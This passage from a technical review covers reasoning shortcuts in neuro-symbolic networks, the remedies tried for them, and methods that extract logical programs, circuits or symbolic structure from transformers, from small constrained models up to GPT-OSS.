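*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives a general formula for this kind of count. Of all the ways a network could map the true atoms to the atoms it reads, the formula counts those that lead to the right answer for every combination of true atoms in the training data. One of these is the correct mapping, and any others are shortcuts. The formula assumes that the input always determines the true atoms and that the atoms always determine a single answer.

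The rules have the largest influence on how many mappings fit the training set. In a simplified driving task, the atoms are a green light, a red light and a pedestrian. One of their eight combinations means "go" and the other seven mean "stop". A network that predicts the three atoms jointly can map each "stop" combination to any of the seven and still output "stop", so 7⁷ = 823,543 mappings fit a complete training set.

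The choice of training examples matters too. Suppose a network with one shared reader learns to add digits from two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right. In the overview, Marconato and colleagues remove every shortcut by adding two examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8. The first forces the network to read 5 as 5, the second then fixes 3, and the original sums fix 4 and 2.

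The training objective and the design of the network also affect how many mappings remain. If only the correct one does, a theorem guarantees that a network that fits the data perfectly has the right atoms. The theorem requires that splitting weight between atoms that imply different answers never raises the reasoning layer's confidence in an answer. Probabilistic logic meets that condition, as do some fuzzy connectives.

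For real networks, which make some mistakes, the overview describes a 2023 result by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth. It applies when the same network reads each of k inputs and the rules give a different answer for each digit when all k inputs show that digit. The error rate on digits is then at most proportional to the k-th root of the error rate on answers. With two digits, a 1% error rate on answers could therefore accompany an error rate on digits of about 10% times a constant. Addition satisfies the condition, since 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on all have different sums, but two-bit XOR does not, since 0 0 and 1 1 both give 0.

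Anyone can run such a count before training a network. The rsbench collection, which Bortolotti and colleagues introduced in 2024, includes a program for this. For the XOR of three bits, the program finds 24 mappings when the training data are complete and 192 when there is only one example. 24 is the six orders of three bits times the four ways to reverse none or two of them, so the mappings seem to include the correct one. Checking only whether two values can be swapped is not enough. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) constructs a task in which no two values can be swapped but a longer cycle of values still fits.

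### Right answers beside wrong atoms

The count includes every available shortcut, but it doesn't measure how often training ends up in one. Marconato and colleagues measured that in their 2023 study, using Logic Tensor Networks, DeepProbLog and the semantic loss. DeepProbLog computes the exact probability of each answer from the probabilities of the atoms, and the semantic loss penalizes a network for atoms that conflict with the answer.

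In one task, the networks added two handwritten digits after training on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, half with two even digits and half with two odd ones. The three designs had F1 scores between 85 and 99 out of 100 on the sums, but none scored above 0.3 on the digits themselves. This is far worse than guessing, so the networks had learned to misread the digits consistently.

The gap was smaller on real photographs from a car's dashboard, with 21 atoms per scene. DeepProbLog scored 71 on the permitted actions and 39 on the atoms.

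The rsbench tests compare these systems with networks that have no built-in rules. The table gives F1 scores for judging whether pictures of coloured shapes follow the same pattern and for choosing actions in computer-generated traffic scenes. The last column gives the traffic scores after the rules change to let an ambulance cross red lights in an emergency.

| | Shapes: answers | Shapes: atoms | Traffic: answers | Traffic: atoms | Traffic, new rules: answers |
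|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 87 | 25 | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Network | 77 | 35 | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Concept-bottleneck model | 36 | 59 | 60 | 61 | 45 |
| Ordinary network | 72 | 33 | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| CLIP | 99 | 32 | 90 | 43 | 81 |

The concept-bottleneck model predicts named atoms and then adds them up with learned weights. It had the best atoms because it was the only model trained with labels for some of its atoms, but its simple final layer could not express the rules well.

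CLIP, a vision-language model pretrained on images with captions, answered almost perfectly on the shapes but had poor atom scores. However, neither CLIP nor the ordinary network outputs atoms, so the researchers had to search their internal numbers for directions that matched each concept, which adds noise. CLIP's performance also fell the least when the rules changed, even though its atom score was the lowest in that task. The atom scores are therefore a poor guide to which of these very different designs will transfer best, and explicit rules did not give the logical systems the advantage one might expect.

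Pretraining could still supply better atoms, since a model that has matched millions of images to captions has probably had to tell colours and shapes apart. But the overview by Marconato and colleagues cites recent studies in which such models failed to identify some basic visual concepts. It also cites work on language models that write both the symbols and the program for a task, and sometimes get high accuracy from symbols that don't match the input.

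### Which remedies worked

The simplest remedy is to make the network process each object separately. In the 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues gave the networks every combination of atoms for two tasks, adding two digits and finding the XOR of three bits. Without separate processing, 83% to 100% of the networks with nearly perfect answers had learned a shortcut, depending on the design and the task, compared with none of those that processed each object separately.

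Both tasks suit this remedy. If the same reader handles every position, swapping 0 and 1 makes the XOR of three bits wrong, though the XOR of two bits would still be right. Likewise, the sum of two identical digits reveals the digit. Separate reading also requires a way to divide the input into objects, which is easy for a row of digits but hard for a street scene.

When the training pairs were incomplete, reading each digit separately was not enough. The next table gives the F1 scores for digits in the task with 16 pairs, where all the networks read digits separately. Reconstruction makes the network redraw the picture from its atoms and some information about handwriting style, and the entropy penalty pushes it to use all ten digits equally often.

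| Added remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for some digits | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Labels and entropy penalty | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Reconstruction fails here because a network that consistently swaps 4 and 6 can still redraw both digits perfectly. It does stop a network from reading two different digits as the same one, since the network could not then redraw both. Labels worked much better with the entropy penalty than alone, although no combination worked for all three designs.

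Training on a second task worked very well. The researchers trained networks on three pairs of digits to predict the sum, the product or both. Scores for the digits were 0 with sums alone and between 38 and 78 with products alone. With both, they were at least 98 in all three designs. The second task has to suit the first, though. In the overview's example with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, also asking which digit is larger removes the shortcut described above but leaves another, which reads 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6.

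On the dashboard photographs, labels for the atoms raised the atoms' score from 39 to 61 but lowered the score for actions from 71 to 68. The labels were poor for some atoms, such as those needed for turning left.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, have the network compare each input with a few labelled examples and choose the most similar concept. They report that, with very few labels, this significantly improved the atoms in the addition task with only even or only odd pairs, on the coloured shapes and on the dashboard photographs. The method depends on the network representing examples of a concept similarly, which is more likely for digits than for "obstacle on the road".

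### When the network also learns the rules

In all these results, a person supplied the correct rules. If training has to find the rules as well, the atoms and the rules can both be wrong in ways that cancel out. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues call these *joint* reasoning shortcuts in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025). For networks that decide whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd, they counted 64 ordinary shortcuts and about 100,000 joint ones.

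The network never received names for its atoms, so Bortolotti and colleagues matched each learned value to the digit it fitted best before scoring. Even so, four designs that learned their own rules scored 90 to 99 on the answers, but only 7 to 49 on the digits and 50 to 54 on the rules, where guessing would do about as well. When the task was to predict the sum itself, which allows no joint shortcuts, the same designs scored at least 80 on the digits and 75 on the rules. The failures on odd sums therefore come mostly from the ambiguity of the task.

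One experiment shows how such a network fails. It was trained on pairs of digits that were both even, both odd, or odd followed by even. A network can fit these pairs by reading each even digit as 0 and each odd digit as 1, then subtracting the second from the first. For an even digit followed by an odd one, an order missing from training, this gives −1, which is not a valid answer. A concept-bottleneck model scored 99 on familiar pairs and 1 on pairs in the new order. Labels for every digit raised the score on the new pairs to 40. It reached 97 only when the researchers also trained the rule layer directly on correct digits, and the learned rules still scored 69 on the new pairs.

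Reconstruction, the entropy penalty and contrastive training (which makes altered copies of an image produce the same atoms) did not improve the digits or rules beyond what labels gave in the main version of the task. Contrastive training did stop the network from merging different digits. A printed rule from such a system may therefore look sensible once someone has named its atoms, yet be wrong about both the atoms and how they combine.

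### Networks that report ambiguous atoms

Some researchers reply that a network doesn't need to resolve the ambiguity if it can report it. In the driving task, it could have high confidence about green lights and low confidence when distinguishing pedestrians from red lights. But with ordinary training, these networks tend to be very confident even when their atoms are wrong, according to the overview by Marconato and colleagues.

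Part of the problem is that most of these networks give each atom an independent probability. Take the picture 1 0 in the XOR task. A network that accounted for the reversal would give a probability of 0.5 to the reading 1 0 and 0.5 to 0 1, both of which lead to the right answer. With independent probabilities, the closest it can get is to give each digit a 0.5 probability of being 1. The wrong readings 0 0 and 1 1 then get 0.25 each, so the right answer has a probability of only 0.5. Training for right answers therefore pushes the network to commit to one reading.

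BEARS addresses this by training 5 to 10 readers and rewarding them for finding different readings that all give right answers. Averaging their outputs leaves high confidence only where they agree. In the experiments summarized in the overview, BEARS made confidence a much better guide to which atoms were sound, and it outperformed other common ways of estimating uncertainty. It also made labelling more efficient, because people could label the atoms on which the readers disagreed. A newer method, NeSyDM, uses a single model that fills in the atoms step by step. It matched or beat BEARS on calibration and on the accuracy of atoms in unfamiliar situations.

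The evidence is weaker when the rules are learned too. In the 2025 experiments by Bortolotti and colleagues, a version of BEARS raised the score for digits from 7 to 30 on odd sums but lowered the score for rules from 50 to 36. On ordinary addition, where there was no ambiguity, the score for answers fell from 91 to 76. Disagreement between readers is good evidence that an atom is ambiguous, but agreement is weaker evidence that its meaning is right, since all the readers may have learned the same shortcut.

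## Extracting logic from ordinary transformers

Built-in atoms and correct rules don't make a network readable if the atoms have the wrong meanings. They may also be unnecessary, because ordinary training may already leave something like atoms and rules inside a transformer. People could then recover them afterwards and keep the standard design. A formula with majority quantifiers exists for every transformer that classifies texts, but it need not explain anything. Researchers have tried to recover something more useful from models ranging from transformers so constrained that their weights convert directly into code, to an unconstrained language model with about 20 billion parameters.

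### Transformers that convert to Python

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restricted a transformer so that each part corresponds to a piece of a computer program. In the resulting Transformer Program, each intermediate result has its own place in a token's vector, which is not the case in an ordinary transformer, and acts as a named variable with a few possible values. An attention head compares one variable of the current token with one variable of the other tokens, using a table of zeros and ones that lists which values match. It then copies a variable from the nearest matching token. A second kind of head counts the matches instead. The feed-forward layers become lookup tables.

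In one task, the input is a string such as "a1b2b2a", and the right output is 1, the number that followed the earlier "a". A program with two heads learned to do this perfectly. The first head copies to each position the symbol just before it. The second looks for a position whose copied symbol matches the current letter and outputs the symbol at that position. As a rule, this is

Answer(x, v) ← Before(z, y) and SameSymbol(z, x) and Symbol(y, v)

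where x is the current position and Before(z, y) means that z comes directly before y.

Training and hardening work much as they do in the Differentiable Logic Machine. The best programs scored over 99% on five of seven algorithmic tasks with inputs of at most 16 symbols. They did worst at ranking symbols by frequency, with 75.7%. Standard transformers did better on most of the tasks, and they led by over 50 percentage points in the hardest setting, which had longer inputs and more symbols. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame training, because a person can write a perfect program of this kind for many of the tasks, but training fails to find it.

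The method also worked on one real language task, marking the names of people, places and organizations in news sentences. The program had an F1 score of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer. Both started from pretrained word vectors, so the result doesn't show how such a program would compare with a pretrained language model.

*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) made the attention more flexible and the move towards discrete choices more gradual. Accuracy at ranking symbols rose from 76.4% to 80.8%, and the program shrank from 1,334 lines to 894. *Weights to Code* (2026) uses another constrained design and fits short algebraic formulas to the trained weights instead of listing separate cases, as a Transformer Program would.

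### Reading the programs to find their bugs

Those scores measure accuracy on individual symbols of an answer. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) also measured how often the whole answer was right. They then changed the training, mostly by adding examples of cases the programs had got wrong.

| Task | Single symbols | Whole answers | Whole answers, revised training |
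|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often each symbol occurs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sort | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% | 57.6% |
| Add two numbers of one or two digits | 75.1% | 2.7% | 76.3% |

The 57.6% is for the soft network before its conversion to code, on a test with more ties than the original one.

Even the counting program, which had a perfect score, made a mistake. Given seven copies of the symbol 4, it answered 6. Its code counts the seven copies correctly, but 7 was missing from its list of possible answers because no training example had needed it. Lee and colleagues ran a second program of the same design on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols and found 42 mistakes, about one in 8,000. A random sample of 2,000 of these inputs would have more than a 75% chance of missing all 42. After retraining with larger counts, all five networks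 were right on every input. Reading the code was enough to find the cause of the failure and a possible fix, and there were few enough inputs to check them all.

The ranking program was much harder to understand. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right ranking is 4, 3, 1, but the program gave 4, 4, 1. One component correctly counted four 4s. The program then multiplied that count by learned weights and added the results to the scores of the possible answers. For second place, this lowered the score of 3 by 8.58 and the score of 4 by 1.45, which turned a narrow lead for 3 into a clear win for 4. The program has over 2,000 lines and 96 attention and feed-forward components, and Lee and colleagues did not work out its full method. It is also only partly logical, because its last step is arithmetic with decimal weights.

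Hardening lowered accuracy here too. At one point in training, the soft network for addition got 90.5% of sums entirely right, while the program extracted from the same weights got 14.2%. In a task of counting how many different symbols occur equally often, all five networks scored above 99.8% while soft, but only one of the five final programs was perfect. Lee and colleagues also tried the changes that Lai-Dang and colleagues had proposed, but runs with those changes scored below the comparison runs.

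### Programs inside small, unconstrained transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) starts from small transformers with no such constraints. The method first rewrites the network as a program whose variables refer to symbols and positions. The rewriting is exact if a fixed linear step can replace each layer's normalization, which rescales the vectors. However, the program grows exponentially with the number of layers, reaching 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer network that finds the most frequent symbol in a text.

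The method then removes everything that hardly affects the output and, where possible, replaces the remaining tables with simple ones such as "same symbol" or "one position earlier". This reduces the 16 million lines to three, which compute each symbol's share of the text and output the symbol with the largest share. A network that copies texts without repeated symbols uses the same two steps as the program for "a1b2b2a", though nothing in its design required them.

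Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program and the network made the same predictions on at least 90% of the inputs. They trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The table shows how often extraction succeeded.

| | Network works on longer inputs | Network fails on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
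| Formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

Transformers of similar size can therefore differ greatly in readability, depending on what they have learned. But the networks from which no program could be extracted are also the most likely to fail on new inputs, which is when an explanation would be most useful. A program can also meet the 90% standard while differing from the network on one input in ten, so its rules need not be sound.

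Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though parts of it might. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) gives some support for this. In a trained language model, fairly simple rules approximated some attention-layer features reasonably well, but other features had no concise description.

### Turning DistilGPT2 and BERT into circuits

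In *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit* (November 2026), Li, Fan and colleagues converted two complete pretrained transformers, DistilGPT2 (82 million parameters) and BERT (109 million), into circuits of predicates that are either true or false. Both networks had learned to assign tweets to one of four emotions.

In the circuit, each token has a *state*, one of a limited number of labels, and the states change from block to block:

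1. A table gives each token its first state, based on the token and its position. It also gives the token a fixed code that depends only on which token it is.
2. For each attention head, small tables turn the state of the current token into a short query code, and the state and fixed code of every other token into short key codes.
3. Another table gives a whole-number score for each combination of codes, with an adjustment for position. Because the codes are short, it needs only a few hundred entries. The head selects every token whose score is close to the highest.
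4. Predicates describe the selection, for example "head 0 selects at least two tokens in state s".
5. Rules of the form "if these predicates are true and that one is false, move to state t" give the token its next state.

In the last block, the true predicates of one token cast whole-number votes for and against each emotion, and the highest total wins.

Li and colleagues replace the last block first and work down towards the input. After each replacement, they retrain the remaining blocks to work with the new circuit. This order lets each new circuit ignore any distinction that the circuit above it doesn't use. It also limits the errors that build up from converting each layer separately and then stacking the results. They train the circuits only on tweets that the original network classified correctly, so that the circuits don't use capacity to copy its mistakes.

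A second version also uses a learned rule, instead of a comparison of scores, to decide which tokens a head selects. The table compares both versions with a "bag of word pieces" model, which adds up a weight for each piece of a word and ignores the order of the pieces. "Agreement" is the share of test tweets on which a model gives the same answer as the original network.

| | DistilGPT2, correct | DistilGPT2, agreement | BERT, correct | BERT, agreement |
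|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 74.7% | 100% | 77.8% | 100% |
| Circuit that compares scores | 66.5% | 69.5% | 70.0% | 71.1% |
| Circuit that selects by rule | 57.4% | 59.7% | 63.7% | 64.2% |
| Bag of word pieces | 64.0% | 65.3% | 64.0% | 65.0% |

The bag of word pieces is the right baseline because it is already easy to read. DistilGPT2 beats it by 10.7 points, and the better circuit keeps only 2.5 of them, or about a quarter. BERT beats it by 13.8 points, and the circuit keeps 6.0. The version that selects by rule, which uses rules for everything except the final vote, did worse than the baseline on DistilGPT2 and about the same on BERT. Attention therefore seems to rely on comparing numbers in a way that these rules could not replace.

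The circuits look better on tweets from other tasks, which none of the models had trained on. The DistilGPT2 circuit agreed with its network 62.1% of the time, compared with 42.8% for the bag of word pieces. For BERT, the figures were 59.1% and 46.3%. The circuits therefore capture something about how the networks respond to text that word weights do not.

### One tweet, traced through the circuit

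Li and colleagues trace the DistilGPT2 circuit's decision on the tweet "So exhausted I could cry", followed by a crying emoji. The circuit correctly answers "sadness", with 1,909 more votes than for "joy". Three predicates have the strongest influence:

| Predicate | Votes for sadness | Votes for joy |
|---|---|---|
| Head 0 selects a token in state A | +127 | −57 |
| Head 0 selects at least two tokens in state B | +94 | −53 |
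| Head 8 selects a token in state A | +82 | −58 |

The token in state A is the last part of the emoji. A rule in the block below put it in that state, and the rule has five conditions. Two heads must select a token in state C (here "cry"), a third must select a token in state D (here the emoji itself), one must select a token with a certain code (here "exhausted"), and another must select no token in state E. The circuit therefore treats the emoji as sad partly because of the words before it, which a bag-of-word-pieces model can't do.

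These three predicates explain part of the circuit's answer. They supply 471 votes, about a quarter of the lead, and another 70 predicates were true of this tweet. The states have no names. State C also contains "miss", "dep" (as in "depression") and "xiety" (as in "anxiety"), so a reader might call it "distress", but that would be a guess from a list of words.

The whole circuit is also very long. If each appearance of a predicate or its negation counts as one condition, the DistilGPT2 circuit has 240,439 conditions and the BERT circuit has 476,916. Reading the DistilGPT2 circuit at one condition per second would take about 67 hours. Only 12,006 of its conditions are in the rules that change states, and nearly all the others are in the tables for attention. These counts exclude the table of first states, which takes up 99% of the circuit's storage.

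It is also unclear how much the circuit explains about the original DistilGPT2, since the two give different answers to three tweets in ten. Li and colleagues also retrained the lower blocks after each replacement, so the states near the input come from a network that had already changed several times. Good accuracy would not show that the circuit explains the original. With only the top one to three blocks replaced, the mixed DistilGPT2 was slightly more accurate than the original (75.2% to 75.7%), yet it gave a different answer to between 9% and 18% of the tweets. Li and colleagues' hardware version exactly reproduces the circuit, but not the original network.

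The circuit is easier to defend as a replacement for the network than as an explanation of it. Anyone who runs the circuit can trace every decision it makes, though it is about eight points less accurate than the network. Li and colleagues estimate that it would also classify a tweet in a few microseconds on specialized hardware, hundreds of times faster than the network does on a graphics card.

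### Symbols in the vectors of a large language model

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied a much larger model without changing its weights. They tested whether its vectors follow a formula that co-author Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987 for storing structures of symbols. The formula combines *fillers*, such as words, with *roles*, such as "subject".

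Suppose the vector for block a is (1, 2) and the vector for block b is (3, 1). Adding them gives (4, 3), whether a is on b or b is on a. The formula avoids this by giving vectors to the roles as well, for example (1, 0) for "upper" and (0, 1) for "lower". It multiplies each number of a filler by each number of its role, which gives a small table, and then adds the tables:

| | Upper block | Lower block | Sum |
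|---|---|---|---|
| a on b | a: (1, 0), (2, 0) | b: (0, 3), (0, 1) | (1, 3), (2, 1) |
| b on a | b: (3, 0), (1, 0) | a: (0, 1), (0, 2) | (3, 1), (1, 2) |

The sums now differ. In full, the formula is

vector = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + c

where ⊗ is the multiplication just described, f₁ is the first filler and r₁ is its role. W and c stretch, mix and shift the numbers, so nobody could spot the structure by looking at the result.

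In the method, called DISCOVER, a person first chooses the fillers and roles. Training then finds the filler and role vectors, along with W and c, that best reproduce the network's own vectors. Finally, the researchers replace the network's vectors with the formula's and check whether the network still answers correctly.

They first applied this to small networks of four designs that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. With roles such as "second from the left and third from the right", the networks gave completely correct answers at least 97% of the time on average after the substitution. When every letter had the same role, the results were poor, as expected if the networks store the order of the letters.

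The main experiment used GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting sentences. The formula replaced the vectors for every variable part of the input, in all 25 layers. The best roles described each word or number's place in the task, such as "adjective of the object", and each token's vector also had to include all the earlier tokens. Accuracy fell most in arithmetic, by 2.36 points.

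### Editing one symbol at a time

Since the formula is a sum, McCoy and colleagues could edit the model's own vectors by subtracting one symbol's contribution and adding another's. For the input −2 + 3 × −4, they replaced the 3 with an 8 in the vectors, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. They also changed the roles of words. When they moved "polite" from the object to the subject in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the model continued as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Over 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

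These edits meet the causal half of the standard that Barez and colleagues set for naming a representation. No other method in this section meets that half in a model of this size. McCoy and colleagues also left some pairs of word and role out of the formula's training, such as a particular word as the subject, and then tested the formula on them. The formula did much better than a strong guessing strategy on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. The model therefore seems to combine words and roles systematically instead of storing each pair separately.

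However, the formula explains little about how the model reasons. It adds up a separate contribution from each symbol, so it cannot capture a result that depends on two symbols together, such as the product of 3 and −4. The model must still compute such results after the substitution, by steps that nobody has explained. McCoy and colleagues accept this limit, as they set out to describe the vectors and leave open how the network produces and uses them.

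Another problem is that the roles come from a program written by the researchers. It parses each input and labels, for example, a letter as the second item in the list called x, then passes these labels to the formula. The formula's success shows that the labels contain enough information for the model to answer, but the model may store less, or use simpler roles that carry the same information.

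One result suggests that the formula can contain more information than the original vectors. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the vector that GPT-OSS computes for the full stop at its end. The network got 71% of complex sentences exactly right from the model's own vectors and 96% from the formula's. The researchers conclude that the model follows the symbolic structure only approximately, and that the formula is a cleaned-up version of what the model computes. This is plausible, but the formula also had an advantage because it used the correct words and positions even when the model's vectors no longer fully encoded them.

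The main test also measures how often a formula's answers are correct, rather than how often they agree with GPT-OSS's. GPT-OSS got about a quarter of the syllogisms wrong, so a formula could match its accuracy without reproducing its mistakes.

### Built-in and recovered logic compared

The table compares these results with those of three designs with built-in logic. Accuracy lost is relative to the soft or unrestricted network, or to a standard transformer.

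| | Scale | What a person can name | Match with the network | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Built in* | | | | |
| Differentiable Logic Machine | Small logic problems | Every atom, through its definition | The program replaces the network | 0 to 76 points |
| MMDRUM | Databases of facts | Every atom | Proved exact on every input | Up to 17 points |
| Oskin's logical units | 125 million parameters | Parts with about 2% of the parameters | No separate program | 3.3 points on grammar |
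| *Constrained or recovered* | | | | |
| Transformer Programs | A few layers | Input variables and many copied or counted values | The program replaces the network | Over 50 points at worst |
| Decompiled transformers | Up to 4 layers | Most steps | Same predictions on at least 90% of inputs | Not reported separately |
| Predicate circuits | 82 and 109 million parameters | Input tokens; states only from lists of words | Same answer on about 70% of tweets | About 8 points |
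| DISCOVER | About 20 billion parameters | Words and roles, chosen in advance | Agreement not measured | Up to 2.4 points |

The methods that work on larger models recover only part of the reasoning. DISCOVER finds something like atoms, with names that pass a causal test, but no rules that lead from one to another. The predicate circuits have complete rules, but their states have no names, and the circuits often fail to match the original network. Without constraints on training, only the small decompiled transformers yielded both a readable method and a close match to the original.

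The clearest advantage of built-in logic is fidelity. A printed program that replaces the network describes exactly what runs, and for restricted networks such as MMDRUM, the rules have been proved to match the network. Measurements on samples of tweets or sums can't provide that guarantee. But only discrete or tightly restricted networks have this advantage. Oskin's model and FOLNet have logical parts, but neither comes with a program that anyone could check.

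The case that built-in atoms are easier to name is weaker. McCoy and colleagues found and edited the role "adjective of the object" in GPT-OSS, which has no place reserved for it, while nobody has checked what FOLNet's atoms mean. A fairer test would train two language models of the same size on the same text, one with built-in logic and one without, and apply the same extraction method to both. None of these studies did that, so the differences in the table also reflect different tasks, model sizes and ideas of what counts as an explanation.
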